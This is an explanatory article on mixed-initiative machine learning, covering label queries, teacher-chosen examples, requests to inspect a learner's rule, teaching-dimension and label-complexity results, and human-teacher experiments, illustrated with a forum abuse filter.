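# Mixed-Initiative Machine Learning: When a Learner Should Ask for Labels and When It Should Ask Its Teacher to Look

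## What is mixed-initiative machine learning?

In mixed-initiative machine learning, a model and the person training it share control of the training. The model is the learner, and the person, who supplies labels, examples or corrections, is the teacher. In conventional training, the teacher prepares a batch of labeled examples, the learner fits a rule to them, and the two don't interact again until someone tests the result. In mixed-initiative learning, either one can start the next exchange, which need not be a question about a single example.

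Suppose a volunteer moderator of a football forum wants a filter for abusive messages, and the forum's archive holds tens of thousands of unlabeled messages. The filter picks one, "that referee is an idiot", and asks whether it is abusive. This is a label query, in which the learner chooses an example and asks for the right answer. The moderator says no, because the forum tolerates rudeness about referees. Some days later, the moderator remembers a message that drove a member away, "nobody would miss you if you left", and gives it to the filter as an example of abuse without being asked. This is human-initiated teaching, in which the teacher decides which examples or corrections to give. The third type of interaction is a request to inspect. The filter shows the moderator what it has learned, such as "abusive if the message contains an insult and the word 'you'", with a sample of the messages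 it sorts each way, and asks the moderator to look for mistakes.

Answering a label query takes the moderator a few seconds and no searching, but the filter can only ask about cases that its own calculations single out. A volunteered example can come from anywhere in the moderator's experience, but the moderator has to guess what the filter still gets wrong. A request to inspect removes some of the guesswork. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) defines this request precisely. The machine presents a summary of its whole rule and asks for a "high-loss" example, meaning one on which its answer is badly wrong. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) describe the main drawback of the same procedure as the effort of reading such a summary, along with the computation required.

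### Labels, rules and the version space

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, here abusive and acceptable. A label is the class that the teacher considers correct for an input. The learner draws its queries from the unlabelled archive, which is called the pool. Inputs are often easy to collect but slow to label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording.

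No learner can consider every conceivable rule. Its hypothesis space, H, is the set of rules that it is able to represent. Its version space, a term that Settles credits to Mitchell's work of 1982, is the part of H that agrees with every label so far:

V = { h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ) }

Suppose a toy version of the forum filter checks each message for an insult, the word "you" and all capital letters. Each of its rules is a list of these features, and a message counts as abusive if it has every feature on the list. Three features give 2³ = 8 possible lists, including the empty one, which marks every message as abusive.

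| Message | Features present | Moderator's label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SHUT UP YOU IDIOT" | insult, "you", capitals | abusive | 8 |
| "you are an idiot" | insult, "you" | abusive | 4 |
| "that referee is an idiot" | insult | acceptable | 2 |
| "see you at eight" | "you" | acceptable | 1 |

The top message is the most obvious abuse in the table, but its label eliminates none of the eight checklists because they all classify it the same way. The label for "You are an idiot" eliminates the four checklists that require capitals. The label for the message about the referee eliminates the empty checklist and the one that requires only an insult. The label for the last message leaves only the checklist that requires both an insult and "you".

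A learner that compared the eight rules in advance would never have asked about the message in capitals. Active learning is training in which the learner picks every example that the teacher labels. Settles describes the principled target for these queries as the region where rules in the version space still disagree. Computing that region exactly takes a lot of computation, so working systems approximate it. A simple approximation is uncertainty sampling, in which the learner asks about the case where the current model's prediction is least certain. For a filter that outputs a probability of abuse, that is the message closest to 50 percent. In Settles's own illustration, a classifier learning to tell baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81 percent accuracy after 30 queries chosen this way, compared with 73 percent after 30 random ones. This was an easy test, with two clear topics in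 equal numbers.

After four labels, the toy filter has one rule left, and that rule is wrong. It lets through "Nobody would miss you if you left", which contains "you" but no insult and no capitals. The filter will not ask about this message because it has no other rule left that would label it differently. It doesn't help much if the moderator volunteers the label. The message is identical to "see you at eight" on the three features the filter checks, so none of the eight rules fits the labels of both messages and the version space is empty. More labels cannot fix this; the filter needs another feature. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists the same difficulty among the open problems of current AI agents, which have to recognise when their own representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach.

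### Choosing, showing and handing over

Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching*, restate the goal of teaching a machine as a sum to minimise:

TeachingRisk(θ) + η · TeachingCost(D)

D is the teaching data and θ is the model the learner fits to it. The risk is the learner's error, the cost is the teacher's time or the number of examples, and η sets the trade-off between them. Anyone who builds a system with that goal must decide who chooses the next example, what the teacher can see, and when control passes between teacher and learner.

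There are more ways to choose an example than the forum case shows. In *Mixed Initiative Interfaces for Learning Tasks*, Wolfman, Lau and colleagues (2001) worked with SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits, such as deleting every comment from a web page's source code, by watching a user make them. They listed eight kinds of exchange between teacher and learner. Four concern where the example comes from, since either side can select an existing one or make one up. When the teacher makes one up, the learner can specify what kind would help. For instance, SMARTedit might ask for a file with a comment that was opened but never closed, and being told that no such file exists would also be informative. The other four concern who does the work. The teacher can solve the example, or the learner can propose a solution and wait for approval, carry on unless the teacher interrupts, or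 run alone.

Taneja and colleagues distinguish the feedback a teacher gives the machine from the "machine state" the machine shows the teacher. An explanation is one form of machine state. A local explanation accounts for one answer, for example, that the filter marked a message because it contained "idiot" and "you". A global explanation summarizes how the model behaves over all inputs, usually with a short list of rules or a small decision tree that stands in for a model too complicated to read. For instance, Popordanoska and colleagues used hepatitis records to extract a rule that predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 with an alkaline phosphate reading above 73. A doctor can easily judge such a rule, but it only approximates the model, so a teacher can end up correcting the summary instead of the model.

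Either the machine or the teacher can choose the examples, and in both cases the teacher may or may not be shown explanations of the model. In plain active learning, the machine chooses and the teacher sees nothing of the model. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) call the model essentially a black box in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. In explanatory active learning, the machine still chooses, but it shows the teacher a prediction and a local explanation with each query. In guided learning, the teacher searches for examples without seeing the model. Explanatory guided learning, Popordanoska and colleagues' method, gives the teacher a global explanation to guide the search.

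The original SMARTedit left the timing to its users, which did not work very well. One person who had let the system start predicting wanted to go back to demonstrating, but the program didn't allow it. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that the machine should normally ask the questions, and that control should pass to the teacher at regular intervals, when the teacher requests a global explanation, or when the machine's own queries no longer have much effect. Agents that carry out long tasks as well as learn have more options, and Mirsky and colleagues have them decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control.

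### Intention, rule and belief

The moderator's intention is that nobody should bully members off the forum. The filter's rule is to look for an insult plus "you". The moderator also has a belief about that rule, based on whatever the filter happens to have shown. A mismatch is a difference between any two of these. For example, after watching the filter handle forty messages correctly, the moderator may believe that it catches cruelty in general. A new label can bring the rule closer to the intention without changing that belief.

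Wolfman and colleagues report that early SMARTedit users gave either too many demonstrations or too few. One user demonstrated an edit ten times, although the system had the right program after two demonstrations. Another stopped after one and then had to click through many wrong predictions to find the correct one. The first user needed to see how much the system had already learned, and better generalisation would not have helped with that.

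*CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) describes a subtler case. Its image-search tool learns to re-rank pictures from examples that a user drags in, and it compares only visual properties such as colour, shape and texture. When the researchers invited people to invent their own rules, some taught it "sports action shots", and many such rules worked surprisingly well. The tool cannot recognise sport, but among the results of a search for "football", action shots may simply be close-ups that show less of the field. The difference between what people meant and what the tool had learned became clear when people with a good visual rule tried to refine it by meaning. They added pictures that fit the subject but looked different, and the ranking changed in ways they found unpredictable.

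Teachers revise their intentions too. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, report that music students training gesture-controlled instruments sometimes changed their goals to suit what the learner could do. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. So finding a mismatch does not by itself show whether the rule, the belief or the intention should change.

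### Where the idea came from

In the late 1990s, interface researchers were arguing over whether software should act on the user's behalf or give the user better tools for acting directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining the two. His test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks to decide whether to wait, ask, or fill in the appointment itself. LookOut learned, at first from about 1,000 sorted messages, but its users wanted to schedule meetings and had no particular interest in training it.

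Wolfman and colleagues applied mixed initiative to teaching a machine learner. They drew partly on mixed-initiative planning systems, in which the user and the program work out a plan as equal participants, and argued that the approach suits machine learning especially well because the user already wants to help the system improve. Their interaction manager recommended the next kind of exchange and let the user overrule it. They ran no formal user study of it, but in informal trials some users resented the intrusion and others were glad of the guidance.

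Two years later Fails and Olsen, in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), described a loop of training, viewing and correcting. Their tool, Crayons, let people without a background in machine learning teach a computer to pick out something in a camera image, such as a hand. The user painted some pixels as hand and others as background, Crayons promptly divided the whole picture using its current rule, and the user corrected its mistakes by painting again. Amershi and colleagues describe the updates in this style of learning as rapid, focused and incremental, small enough for a user to see what each correction did. Crayons never asked the user for labels, and *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from Brigham Young University, points out that it gave no guidance on which pixels to label or when the job was complete. The thesis tests seven active-learning techniques as a remedy.

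In CueFlik, users volunteered pictures, the tool offered the ones nearest its boundary between good and bad matches, and the re-ranked results showed what it had learned. In a twelve-person experiment, participants made better rules, from fewer examples and in less time, when the screen showed only the top and bottom of the ranking instead of all of it. Fogarty and colleagues suspect that people who saw the full ranking kept adding examples from its uncertain middle after those examples had stopped helping. Offering the pictures the tool was uncertain about made no detectable difference to the quality of the rules, though a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed with so few participants.

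None of these systems gave reasons for its answers. Teso and colleagues trace the combination of explanations and interactive learning to a framework called explanatory debugging and its prototype, EluciDebug. EluciDebug sorted emails, showed which words counted towards each category and by how much, and let users change those weights. Users also chose which emails to correct. In explanatory active learning, which came later, the machine again chose the examples. Popordanoska and colleagues objected that if the learner explains only the cases it asks about, the teacher learns nothing about the rest. They therefore turned to global explanations and examples chosen by the teacher, and suggested that a system could alternate between this teacher-led style and the machine-led one "in a mixed-initiative fashion". Their experiments, which used simulated teachers, focused on the teacher-led style,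 and they left the alternation to future research.

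## Does sharing the choice of examples reduce the number of labels needed?

Label complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) calculated it for three arrangements: the learner chooses every example, the teacher chooses every example, or the teacher starts and the learner takes over. In their analysis, the last arrangement is the safest because it keeps most of the label savings from a good teacher while limiting the labels wasted if the teacher is poor. The saving is largest when positive examples are rare. It seems considerably smaller when measured in the teacher's time instead of labels.

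### What a good teacher can save

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, with everything at or above it counting as positive. If the learner picks the examples, it can do no better than binary search. It asks about 0.5, discards half the range, and asks about the midpoint of what remains. Reaching a precision of ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries, which is about 10 for a precision of 0.001 and 20 for 0.000001. A teacher who knows the cut-off can show the learner where it is with two examples at any precision, a negative just below it and a positive just above.

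The teaching dimension (TD) of a rule is the size of the smallest set of examples that teaches it. Suh and colleagues take the concept from Goldman and Kearns (1995) and add a tolerance, so that a set teaches the rule if every rule left in the version space has an error within ε of the best. Without the tolerance, no finite set could teach a cut-off on a continuous line.

TD is at most AL, the number of labels that active learning needs. When an active learner reaches the required accuracy, the examples it asked about and their labels form a set that teaches the rule, and TD is the size of the smallest such set.

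The two numbers differ because the teacher knows the answers. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, express this in bits, where one bit is a halving of the remaining possibilities. A learner can't predict the answer to a useful question. If a fraction m of the possibilities imply "yes", the answer is worth on average

H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

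bits. This is never more than one, and it reaches one only when the question splits the possibilities evenly. The teacher can pick an example whose answer eliminates far more than half of them.

Sharing the choice of examples sometimes saves no labels. The forum filter's rule, "insult and 'you'", has a teaching dimension of three, which means that the three labels that singled it out from the eight checklists were the fewest that could. A learner that starts from a message with all three features and asks about dropping each feature in turn also needs three labels. It needs so few because, unlike most learners, it starts with a positive example that it doesn't have to ask about. Every checklist marks the message with all three features as abusive.

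### One handover and three kinds of teacher

Suh and colleagues analyse a simple mechanism in which the teacher first provides at most TD examples. The learner then starts active learning from these examples and requests labels until it can guarantee the required accuracy. If the teacher's examples already suffice, it requests none.

The guarantee depends on the teacher. An optimal teacher gives exactly a smallest teaching set. A seed teacher falls short of that but gives at least one positive example from each region where positives occur. Everyone else is a naive teacher, including people whose examples carry correct labels but are of no use to the learner. These are the worst cases, with AL_B standing for the cost of "blind search", the stage in which an active learner is still looking for its first positive:

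| Who chooses the examples | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher first, then learner | TD | TD + (AL − AL_B) | TD + AL |
| Learner only | AL | AL | AL |
| Teacher only | TD | no limit | no limit |

The teacher-only row has no limit because a teacher can go on indefinitely without giving the machine enough to identify the rule, or stop too early. Someone teaching a cut-off might give only positive examples, each further above it than the last, and no number of these would determine the cut-off. With a cap of TD examples, a useless teacher wastes at most TD labels, and since TD is at most AL, the total is at most twice the number of labels that active learning needs alone. The machine must know the cap in advance. This is easy for cut-offs, where TD is always two, but for many kinds of rule TD depends on which rule the teacher has in mind.

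Blind search matters when the positives lie in an interval, with negatives on both sides. After a negative answer, the learner doesn't know which side the positives are on, so it can't halve the range. It has to try points on an ever finer grid (1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on) until it finds a positive. If the interval is wider than ε, this takes at most 2/width queries. The learner can then run a binary search from that point for each end of the interval, and the two searches together take 2 log₂(2/ε) queries.

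For an interval of width 0.01 and a precision of 0.001, the numbers are:

- blind search: 2/0.01 = 200 queries
- two binary searches: 2 log₂(2000) ≈ 22 queries
- active learning alone: about 222 labels
- optimal teacher: 4 labels, one on each side of each end
- seed teacher: at most 4 + 22 = 26 labels
- naive teacher: at most 4 + 222 = 226 labels

So letting the teacher go first could add four labels or save about 200. The potential saving is large because, by the entropy formula, a question with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a "yes" provides about 0.08 bits on average, while a single positive example from the teacher provides more than six.

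The seed teacher loses this advantage when the interval is wide. At a width of 0.5, active learning needs at most 26 queries in total, including at most 4 for blind search, and the seed teacher's bound is the same. Blind search takes many more queries in higher dimensions. For a box in d dimensions whose narrowest side is w, the search bound is 2/wᵈ, or 2,000 queries for a side of 0.1 in three dimensions. Abusive messages in a forum archive are more like the small box than the wide interval.

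Reviewers disagreed about how much of this was new. In the reviews released by ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, one reviewer called the general results "fairly obvious" and thought the study of human teachers was the main contribution. Another found no novel results, and a third recommended acceptance because nobody had formally analysed the topic before.

### Teaching a robot the price of a car

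For that study, Suh and colleagues recruited 481 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to teach a robot assistant which car prices were acceptable. In the cut-off task, prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000 and anything up to $19,000 was acceptable. In the interval task, prices ran from $500 to $1,500 and the acceptable ones lay between $1,260 and $1,360. The instructions described the type of rule that the robot could learn and asked for as few examples as possible. Each person worked under one arrangement only. These are the results for people who had no training in how to teach:

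| | Cut-off task | Interval task |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest teaching set | 2 | 4 |
| Labels when the robot chose every example | 14 | 26 |
| Mean labels under shared control | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Optimal teachers under shared control | 50.0% (19 of 38) | 38.7% (12 of 31) |
| Optimal teachers when the person chose every example | 31.6% (12 of 38) | 32.4% (12 of 37) |
| Person-led sessions that ended before the rule was taught | 39.5% (15 of 38) | 59.5% (22 of 37) |

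Shared control halved the number of labels on average, but the averages combine two very different groups. Half of the people in the cut-off task needed only two labels, so the other half must have averaged about 11. In the interval task, the people who weren't optimal averaged about 19. Both figures are below those for active learning, but by much less than the overall averages are.

Part of the benefit came from making people stop once they had given enough examples. In the cut-off task, 20 of the people with full control began with a perfect teaching set, and 8 of them then added more examples. In a pilot, one person gave the four prices that determined the interval, then entered every acceptable price between them. Under shared control, the robot would have ended the session after the fourth price. Stopping too early was more common. Many people stopped while several rules still fitted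 their examples, and because nobody else could take the initiative, the robot never learned the right one.

The 14 and 26 in the table are closer to calculations than to findings, because a fixed search with correct answers always takes the same number of steps. Suh and colleagues also dropped everyone who had mislabelled any price, 13 people in the cut-off task and 46 in the interval task, because the theory assumes correct labels. In the slides for the paper's conference talk, Zhu, Suh and Amershi (2016) report that 19 of the 39 people who only answered the robot's questions in the interval task had made a mistake, so the figure of 26 labels describes about half of that group.

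Across the study, 3.5 percent of labels were wrong. The rate was higher for prices that the robot asked about (4 percent) than for prices that people entered themselves (2.2 percent). Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to examples they didn't choose. One wrong answer sends a binary search into the wrong half of the range, and a learner that treats every label as correct can't recover. A shorter session leaves fewer chances for a wrong answer, so the exclusions probably hide an advantage of sharing. Because of the exclusions, the experiment also can't show how well the mechanism works with a careless teacher.

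### Showing people how to teach

If the saving depends on optimal teachers, it makes sense to try to help more people teach optimally. The robot has no access to the person's rule, but it can generate a different rule of the same type, compute the smallest teaching set for it, and show that set to the person as a hint. In the cut-off task, the hint explained that someone with a limit of $20,000 could say that $20,000 is acceptable and $20,001 is not. In the interval task, where a pilot had shown that people understood the robot only shallowly, some participants instead worked through a step-by-step tutorial that showed on a number line what each example rules out and ended with three short quizzes.

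The share of optimal teachers rose in every condition, and the tutorial raised it more than the sample sets did. Some people who saw only the sample sets appear to have copied the pattern without understanding it. One wrote, "I followed the examples given based on other prices." Many people who now gave the right examples still added unnecessary ones, sometimes early enough to use up the limited turns they had before the robot took over.

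People's comments suggest why. Several believed the robot needed a typical case as well as the borderline ones, and added a price from the middle of the acceptable range. In the cut-off task, some thought they were teaching a range, despite instructions to the contrary. Misunderstandings like these increase the number of labels needed, even when every label is correct.

It is doubtful whether this kind of training would carry over to realistic learners. An ICML reviewer pointed out that a learner for text or images works with features that mean little to a person, so there may be no way to describe an invented rule to the teacher. People can easily see which rules are left on a number line, but they can't do the same with a language classifier.

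### Two examples from the teacher, the rest from the learner

Suh and colleagues build on earlier work in which the teacher and the learner each choose some of the examples in a single teaching sequence. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) had people teach a virtual agent about objects made of a top piece and a bottom piece. Each piece has a shape, a colour and a size, which gives six features. Each rule is a conjunction, like one of the forum filter's checklists. For example, a HOUSE is any object with a pink triangle on top of a square, and the sizes of both pieces and the colour of the square don't matter.

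The shortest way to teach HOUSE takes five examples. The first is any house, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules because each of the six features may or may not matter. The second is a house that differs from the first in all three irrelevant features, which cuts the 64 rules to 8. The last three are near misses, each changing one relevant feature, which reduce the rules to 4, then 2, then 1.

The teacher is better at the second step, and the learner at the last three. The teacher knows which features are irrelevant, so changing them all at once carries no risk. If the learner changed several features and the answer was "not a house", it could not determine which change was responsible. For people, the hard part of the near misses is keeping track of which features are still untested, which a program does easily. In an earlier experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, most people who tried to follow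 the whole sequence lost track at this stage and either stopped too early or began testing the agent to find out where it was uncertain.

A learner that starts with no examples may need from 10 to 64 queries to learn a conjunction of six features. The upper figure is again a blind search, for a single positive object among 64. Given one positive example, the learner needs at most six queries, one for each feature. The second positive example reduces these to three. So the first example accounts for most of the saving in this case, and people tend to give it without prompting.

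The second example becomes valuable when most features are irrelevant. If only three of 100 features matter, a learner that tests features one at a time needs 100 queries after one positive example, but only three after two. With one example, a learner could reduce the 100 queries to roughly 20 by changing features in groups and splitting only the groups that mattered.

In the follow-up experiment, the agent asked a question only when the person pressed a button marked "Any questions?". One group used the button as they liked. The mixed-initiative group was told to give the two positive examples first, then press the button and answer. Everyone in the mixed-initiative group taught the rule completely, with sequences at or near the minimum length. Their examples were also significantly more informative on average than those of the other group and those of people in the earlier experiment who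 taught without queries, whether or not they had guidance.

Each condition had only 10 people. The mixed-initiative group had received half of an optimal strategy along with the ability to hand over, so comparing it with the group that used the button freely can't separate the effect of sharing from that of good instructions. The comparison with the guided teachers is more informative, since they had instructions for the entire sequence and still did worse, but those two groups were in different experiments.

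### Counting time instead of labels

All of these results count every label equally, however long it takes to provide. In the interval task, people answered the robot's questions at 17.3 labels a minute, or about 3.5 seconds each, and produced their own examples at 2.8 a minute, or about 21 seconds each. At these rates, four self-chosen examples take 86 seconds and 26 answers take 90, so an optimal teacher saves 22 labels but only about 4 seconds. Sessions averaged 56.5 seconds when the person chose the examples and 63 seconds when the robot did. Even this small difference overstates the advantage of person-led sessions, because well over half of them ended without the robot being taught.

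Asking the teacher to look for an example is more likely to save time when blind search takes many queries. If the same rates held for the interval of width 0.01, the 200 blind queries would take more than eleven minutes, so a teacher could spend that long looking for one positive example without losing time. Whether a teacher can find one in that time depends on the task. The buyers in the experiment had the acceptable prices in front of them, but a moderator with tens of thousands of messages has to remember an abusive one or search for it. Suh and colleagues expect choosing examples to take more extra effort as the inputs become more complicated.

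Researchers in this field rarely measure human effort well. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reviews tools that learn to outline objects in images from people's corrections, and argues that researchers should compare methods at equal human effort. With one such tool, Cellpose 2.0, an annotator who corrected the model's outlines between rounds of training drew 167 objects by hand instead of 663. Total effort may not have fallen by three quarters, because the count of drawn objects excludes the time spent inspecting and correcting. RootPainter's developers allowed equal time for each method when they compared marking their model's mistakes with labelling images in full. They found no significant difference in the accuracy of measurements on new images, but only two people did the annotating, so the result doesn't establish that the methods are equally good.

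Queries can annoy teachers as well as take up their time. Cakmak and Thomaz mention an earlier study in which a robot learned no faster under shared control than when it asked questions constantly, but people preferred shared control because the constant questions annoyed them.

### When control changes hands more than once

In both mechanisms, the teacher chooses examples first and then only answers the learner's questions. A moderator who remembered a second kind of abuse after the learner took over could not bring it up.

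*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives a theoretical argument for this order. It considers robots that learn what a person wants from demonstrations and from questions about which of several movements the person prefers, and it proves that demonstrations followed by questions provide at least as much information as the reverse. This is because the robot can aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear, while a demonstration is equally useful whenever it arrives. In simulations, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found that starting with the demonstration was consistently better when there was only one, but that the difference became very small with more demonstrations.

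The proof treats demonstrations as passive, meaning that people choose them without regard to what the robot has learned or what they have already shown it. But we return control to a teacher because people can respond to the learner's progress. Suh and colleagues left open what would happen if teachers gave examples in batches between queries, and later theory provides part of an answer.

In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, Wang, Singla and Chen (2021) study a version in which control alternates in every round. The learner asks for a label, and the teacher supplies it along with an extra example that the teacher chooses. With an optimal teacher who can choose freely, the total number of examples lies between TD and 2·TD. The upper limit holds because the teacher can present a smallest teaching set one example at a time, and in the worst case the learner's question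 adds a useless label to each round. For an interval, that means at most eight labels, compared with four when the optimal teacher goes first. Alternation therefore doesn't reduce the number of labels needed with an optimal teacher, so any benefit has to come from helping imperfect ones.

Wang and colleagues' results for an imperfect teacher are mixed. A greedy teacher picks whichever example eliminates the most rules in the current round, but each example also changes what the learner asks next. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the learner and greedy teacher together need more labels than the learner alone. In simulations with pictures of insects, a greedy teacher with a free choice of examples reduced the average number of labels needed. When the teacher had to choose from a small set, such as the pictures most similar to the learner's query but with the opposite label, the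 pair usually did worse than the learner alone. Those examples mostly repeated information the learner already had from the query.

Similar examples with opposite labels can be extremely powerful if the learner knows exactly how the teacher picks them. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, assume that the teacher answers each query with its label and the nearest example that has the other label. Whatever point the learner asks about in the cut-off task, the nearest point on the other side is the cut-off itself, so one query is enough. The effect on other types of rule varies:

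| Rule to learn | Queries answered with labels only | Queries answered with a nearest contrast too |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, to precision ε | about log(1/ε) | 1 |
| Box in k dimensions, to precision ε | about k·log(1/ε) | 2 |
| Checklist over m features | m | 1 |
| One positive item among n | n − 1 | 1 |
| Whether an odd number of certain features is present, out of m | m | at least m − 1 |

The checklist row applies to the forum filter. Suppose the filter requests a label for a message with no insult, no "you" and no capitals. The moderator labels it acceptable and offers the nearest abusive message, "you idiot". The insult and the "you" must both be necessary for abuse, because otherwise there would have been a nearer abusive message. These two labelled messages replace three ordinary labels. The number of labels falls below the teaching dimension because the filter learns from the moderator's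 choice of message as well as from the label.

It also makes the filter fragile. If the moderator carelessly offered "YOU IDIOT", the filter would conclude that abuse has to be in capitals, and would discard the correct rule. Even a small loosening of the agreement can remove the benefit. When the teacher may offer any contrasting example within a distance set by the learner, the cut-off task again needs about log(1/ε) queries. Mansouri and colleagues accept that perfect knowledge of the teacher's method is often unrealistic. They have in mind cases where the teacher is a program, such as a checker that returns the smallest input on which a piece of software fails. Sporring similarly argues that learners that reason about why a teacher chose an example can lose their advantage if people don't teach the way the learner assumes.

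Teachers also need to know what the learner has already learned. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni, a robot learned a person's preferences from pairs of options. To reach the same accuracy, it needed about 1.6 rounds for each dimension of the preference when it chose the pairs, and about 0.8 when a teacher with perfect knowledge of the robot's state chose them. When four teachers took turns without seeing what the others had taught, the robot needed 1.1 rounds, because the teachers spent some on things it already knew. That is still fewer than when the robot chose, but these teachers were programs that chose well given their outdated picture of the robot. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran sessions with 101 human teachers, but their analysis leaves out the sessions in which the robot chose the pairs, so human teachers have yet to be compared with the robot's own questions.

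## Which mistakes can a learner not find by asking for labels?

An unknown unknown is a case the learner gets wrong with high confidence. A learner that asks only about cases it is unsure of will rarely ask about these, however many labels the teacher gives. The usual remedy is to have a person search for them. Searching works well when the class is rare, but finding an example takes more work than labeling one, and people tend to find the kinds of mistake they already had in mind.

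### How confident errors stay hidden

Suppose the forum's archive holds 50,000 messages, of which 500 are abusive. Insults account for 400 of these, and the other 100 fall into four groups of 25, such as veiled threats and messages urging someone to leave. The filter now weighs every word, so it could represent all of these, but the moderator's starting examples were all insults. The filter gives "I know which bus you take home" a 2 percent chance of being abusive and asks about messages near 50 percent, which are mostly banter. The answers help it tell banter from insults but don't change the 2 percent estimate. If the filter sorted everything else perfectly, it would be 99.8 percent accurate and still miss a fifth of the abuse. Asking about random messages would eventually turn up the missing groups, but each question has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a given group.

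The toy filter with three features failed because it could not represent the difference. This filter has the features but lacks the examples. In principle, it could detect the gap, since some rule in its hypothesis space classifies the threats as abusive and disagrees with the other rules. But a hypothesis space that rich contains such a rule for almost any message, so the rules would disagree about nearly every message in the archive and the learner would be back to guessing. Working systems avoid this by fitting one model and extending it to unfamiliar messages, which causes the false confidence.

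Attenberg and Provost (2009) observed this in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*. Their learner had to pick out science posts, about one in 80, from a collection of newsgroup messages. It requested 30 labels at a time, and after each round they ranked every post by the model's estimate. Performance rose quickly, then stalled while whole groups of science posts barely moved in the ranking. Performance improved again only after the learner had used up the posts it was less certain about.

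That model was a simple one that counted words. A pretrained language model might do better, because it already places threats and insults close together. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this with DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model, which they trained to find hate speech against religious groups. Such comments made up 1.34 percent of the training data. The learner started with 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments, then requested 1,000 more labels. These are the shares of hateful test comments that it caught, averaged over 25 runs:

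| How the learner chose its questions | Hate against Muslims | Hate against the seven other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Least certain comments | 10% | 2% |
| At random | 49% | 17% |
| Comments spread out to cover the pool (Core-Set) | 30% | 16% |
| Comments least like those already labelled (discriminative active learning) | 53% | 55% |

Asking about doubtful cases did worse than asking at random, even for the group in the starting examples. But the last row shows that a learner can find many of its confident errors through labels alone if it stops using its confidence to choose questions. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, and asks about those the classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 were about groups missing from the starting set. Core-Set also ignores the model's confidence,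 but it did no better than chance, and Silcock and Löwe's experiments don't explain why.

Every method was far from a solution, since more than four in five of the comments that the classifier flagged were false alarms. The problem disappeared on an easier task, where the learner had to find world news and sports articles but started with only world news. Every active method recovered 86 to 91 percent of the sports articles. These results come from two data sets and one small model, so they don't show how larger models behave. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) notes that earlier work combining active learning with large pretrained models had not systematically examined rare classes. *Illuminating Blind Spots* describes small language models as especially prone to unknown unknowns, so the table may overstate the problem for large ones.

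### Asking whether the whole rule is right

The theory of learning from queries offers a different kind of question for this situation, the equivalence query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) distinguishes it from the membership query, which presents one case and asks whether it belongs to the concept. A label query does the same when there are two classes. An equivalence query presents an entire rule and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a case that the rule gets wrong. The request to inspect is a practical adaptation of the equivalence query.

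Angluin gives the example of a program learning which poker hands beat which. With a membership query, the program can ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer covers that pair of hands. With an equivalence query, it can propose the rule that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can reply with the twos and the jacks as a counterexample, and the program then has to give up a rule it might otherwise have kept.

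Asking the teacher to look helps most when positives are very rare. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 messages is abusive. A learner that asks about messages individually may need 1,023 questions. Proposing each message in turn as the only abusive one is no faster, because the teacher can reply each time that the proposed message is harmless. But if the learner proposes that no message is abusive, which it already knows is false, one exchange is enough, because the only possible counterexample is the abusive message.

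Angluin gives a general version of the trick. The learner proposes the majority vote of all the rules it has left, even if that vote isn't one of the rules. Any counterexample then rules out at least half of them, so N rules take at most about log₂ N exchanges. For the toy filter's eight checklists, the majority vote marks a message as abusive only if it has an insult, "you" and capitals. The moderator gives the counterexample "you are an idiot", which eliminates the four checklists that require capitals. The majority vote of the remaining four is "insult and 'you'", and the moderator accepts it. This takes two exchanges instead of three labels, so the gain is small when positives are easy to find.

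In the case of the 1,024 messages, the moderator now does the search, and it counts as one exchange in the theory however long it takes. Angluin also doubted that an expert could reliably answer equivalence queries, and suggested instead drawing random cases, having the expert label them, and accepting the rule if it matches every label. A rule that is wrong on 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 such checks. A filter whose only fault is missing one group of 25 messages in 50,000 would pass 86 percent of the time.

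In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave crowd workers something close to an equivalence query. They showed them a rule that approximated the model's decisions and asked them to find a case that fitted the rule but that the model got wrong.

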